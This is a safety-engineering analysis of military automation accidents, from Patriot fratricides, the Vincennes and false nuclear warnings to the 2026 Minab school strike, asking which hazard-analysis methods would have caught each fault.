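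Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at a track the computer has classified as a threat. The first available launcher fired, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. The National Interest's *U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* dates the loss to 2 April and reports that commanders then barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes.

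Standby was a safe state, but leaving it was also the last human step before a launch. A failure table would probably have included the false track but missed that the order to bring launchers to ready could allow the computer to fire. An analyst using STPA would have asked when that order was unsafe, and the answer was whenever the computer was in automatic mode. Designers could have made the computer leave automatic mode whenever a launcher went to standby, so that firing would need a separate command.

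Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was less likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews in its guidance not to use the mode. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, even though crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

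Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles (Ding 2024, *Machine Failing*), but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operator training. Years before the accidents, people had identified two of the components that mattered. More analysis would have helped only if someone had been required to act on it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US warship Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

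The ship's Aegis system measured the airliner's altitude correctly and showed that it was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Aegis did not display how fast an altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

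Ding reports two other possible explanations. The crew may have misread the aircraft's decreasing distance as decreasing altitude. Or Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told about the Navy aircraft, which was in fact descending. The evidence does not show which mistake the crew made, but a clearer display could have prevented any of the three.

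A failure table would probably have omitted the display problem because the radar and computer produced accurate data. The present software grading tables would give the display the strictest index, because an operator had to act on it immediately and a misleading one could kill people. Asking what the operator needed to know would have led more directly to a remedy, such as an arrow for "climbing" or "descending" and an alert when a track number changed.

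The crew could have held fire and kept tracking the aircraft, but they would have risked being attacked if it was an F-14. Knowing the aircraft's actual path would have made waiting easier to justify.

Some criticism of Aegis predates the accident. Congressional auditors collected their evidence between September 1987 and March 1988 and found many limits in its testing. Crews could work out roughly when and from which direction a test threat would appear. By contrast, the Pentagon's 153-page accident report referred to the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA. A designer who relied on that report would learn much more about the captain's decisions than about how the display came to be built.

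### Two false nuclear warnings

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol by refusing to report the warning as a confirmed attack. *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (Malvisi, 2026) says he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The usual explanation is that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

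Invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose one real attack in 1,000 would begin with only five missiles, while one false alarm in ten would show five. Seeing five would then cut the odds of a real attack, relative to a false alarm, by a factor of 100, so an operator can get useful evidence even from a faulty warning.

The safe state was to treat the warning as unconfirmed and look for evidence from another kind of sensor. Petrov did this by disobeying, and a more obedient officer might not have. An analyst should therefore give the system little credit for its human safeguard. The design could have required independent confirmation before anyone reported an attack, although waiting for it would have left less time to respond to a real one.

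In 1979, American missile warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Ding attributes the alert to exercise data entering the system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. An analyst might not have predicted that coincidence but could have asked what would happen if exercise data reached the live system. Running exercises on separate equipment would have removed the danger, regardless of what caused the mix-up.

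### Ding's case for looking earlier

Scholars of military accidents usually choose between two theories. "Normal accidents" theory holds that disasters are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly affects others. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies this view to autonomous weapons. The more hopeful theory of high reliability organizations holds that experienced crews can manage dangerous technology if they learn from failures and their commanders defer to expertise.

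Ding objects that both theories focus on what happens after software enters service. By then, contractors and procurement officials have already made many of the important decisions. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers set the requirements, write the program and let operators try it near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because developers build confusing displays, fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and discover some faults too late to fix them cheaply.

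The second problem contributed to a Patriot failure in 1991, when a battery did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's timing software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Restarting it would have restored the precision, so even a warning after a set number of hours might have helped.

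In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the steering system into backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let crew at different stations take control. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Crews had regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid accidental rudder changes. The backup mode created a hazard of its own by making it harder to know who was steering, and a hazard analysis of the change between modes could have identified that problem while the ship was still in port.

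Ding's positive example is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, had developed the flight-planning tool with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The military directed 2,627 flights in the operation and flew out more than 120,000 people.

Ding's criticism of the rival theories is convincing in several places. Normal accidents theory fits the false track behind the F/A-18 loss fairly well, but it does not explain why known faults in Patriot's identification equipment stayed unfixed. Better training would not have added the missing indicator to the Aegis display. The McCain's captain was free to work around the system, which high reliability theory tends to treat as a strength, but that freedom removed protection.

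The evidence that waterfall development causes accidents is weaker. Suppose 95 percent of military systems of the period used it. Three accidents picked at random would then all involve waterfall systems about 86 percent of the time (0.95³), even if the process made no difference. A fair test would compare accident rates under both processes. The Kabul case does not provide that comparison, because it lasted 17 days and a planning error there was unlikely to cause a shootdown. Ding acknowledges that continuous updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command.

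Whatever the answer to that question, designers should have operators try the display and the modes while both are still easy to change, and should include the operators' complaints in the hazard analysis.

### Uncrewed boats in Navy tests

Trials of newer systems have produced similar accidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California. While staff tried to fix the software, a second uncrewed boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

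The reports do not give enough detail to identify the faulty component or to tell whether a learned model contributed. They do show that stopping is an incomplete safe state for a boat with others nearby, because the other boats must also detect it, or receive a warning, in time to avoid it. The safe state for towing is easier to specify. The crew should be able to disconnect the engine physically so that no software command can start it.

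### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, an attack on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a count of 157, which it attributes to a UN mission, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

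Three facts are fairly well established. At least one American missile hit the school, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in July, although the government had not directly accepted blame. American forces also used AI-assisted targeting in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes senior officials confirming that they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Finally, the military's information about the site was out of date, according to accounts that differ on AI's role.

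What AI contributed to this particular strike is disputed:

- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.
- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed overreliance on AI, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a title that goes further than the findings do.
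- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion.
- Claude's part is unclear too. The Decoder repeats the report that it suggested the first day's targets. The New York Times describes it as helping to identify points of interest without directly creating targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

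The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October. Several of these accounts could be true at once. Maven could have recommended a site because the site's record was old, and a person could have approved the recommendation without checking. In that case, designers could not work out what to change from either "AI did it" or "a human did it". No one has established that a model misidentified a current image of the school as a military building.

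The role of old intelligence in the Minab school strike is easier to analyze. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting software had alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that investigators found a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and computer systems that did not share information.

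If these reports are right, the software had a monitor that detected the problem, but the detection did not trigger a safe state. A stronger design would have removed the site from the target list until somebody compared old and new satellite pictures. Semafor reports that current pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison. The building could not move, so waiting would probably have done little harm unless the site posed an immediate threat. If delay did 1 unit of harm and an attack on a school did 999, the earlier rule for stopping would call off the strike whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.1 percent. An unchecked record about ten years old could not justify 99.9 percent confidence in the target.

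The pace of the campaign may help explain the reported bypass. With about 1,000 targets in a day, staff would face the same backlog as an operator with too many proposals to check. Requiring a fresh check only for records more than two years old would shorten that backlog. AI can therefore contribute to a wrong attack even if each proposal is as accurate as a human analyst's. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough.

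AI might also help to prevent such attacks. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An AI check could detect a new wall by comparing recent pictures with the target record, but it would add little protection if it read only the old record.

### Which methods would have found the faults

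The table gives a judgement for six of the cases, on the assumption that competent analysts had considered the system in the setting where it was eventually used.

| Case | Failure table or fault tree | Search for unsafe commands |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably: hidden IFF fault and only one source of identification | Probably: firing without the wider air picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Partly: the false track | Probably: "ready" means "fire" in automatic mode |
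| Vincennes, 1988 | Unlikely: accurate data, misleading display | Probably: operator can't easily see a climb |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Probably: one kind of sensor could raise the alarm | Probably: attack reported without confirmation |
| McCain, 2017 | Partly: loss of steering control | Probably: several stations can take control |
| Minab, 2026 | Partly: wrong target record | Probably: approval based on old information |

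Displays caused problems on the Vincennes and the McCain. Identification data was missing, wrong or out of date in the Tornado and Minab cases. In the F/A-18 and McCain cases, the danger came from a mode that changed what an ordinary action did. Many of the remedies, such as an arrow on a screen or a block on old records, were cheap compared with the weapon.

For the armed aircraft, these cases suggest adding the map of homes and other protected sites to the list of consequential components. The map needs a date, and the aircraft should block attacks near a town if the map is too old. Designers should also check what each command does in every mode.

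### How far these cases can be trusted

It is easy to say that a method would have caught an accident once you know how the accident happened. McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado is careful, but it came almost ten years after the event and drew on the official findings. An analyst in 2002 might have listed the same scenario as one of 960 and never got to examining it. Hawley accuses an Army board of the same hindsight bias. The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Warnings given before the accidents, such as Jaffe's and Hawley's own, are stronger evidence that people could have found the faults in time.

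Secrecy limits the evidence too. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary says investigators often lacked the data to identify exact causes. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, Central Command had held an initial version of the Minab investigation since April. Outsiders have to rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect a programme or blame another office.

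Six cases are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the methods would have found the fault in all six, a method that finds the fault only 61 percent of the time would do the same in about one of every 20 sets of six cases (0.61⁶). The cases aren't a random sample either, since famous accidents get more investigators and clearer explanations.

The largest gap is the lack of a public record of failures that safeguards stopped. Suppose the armed aircraft's limit check blocks 95 of every 100 wrongful launches. Accident investigators would see only the five it missed, and might conclude that the check was useless even though it prevented most of the deaths. To judge a safeguard fairly, a force has to record every trip, whether it was correct, and what would probably have happened without the safeguard.
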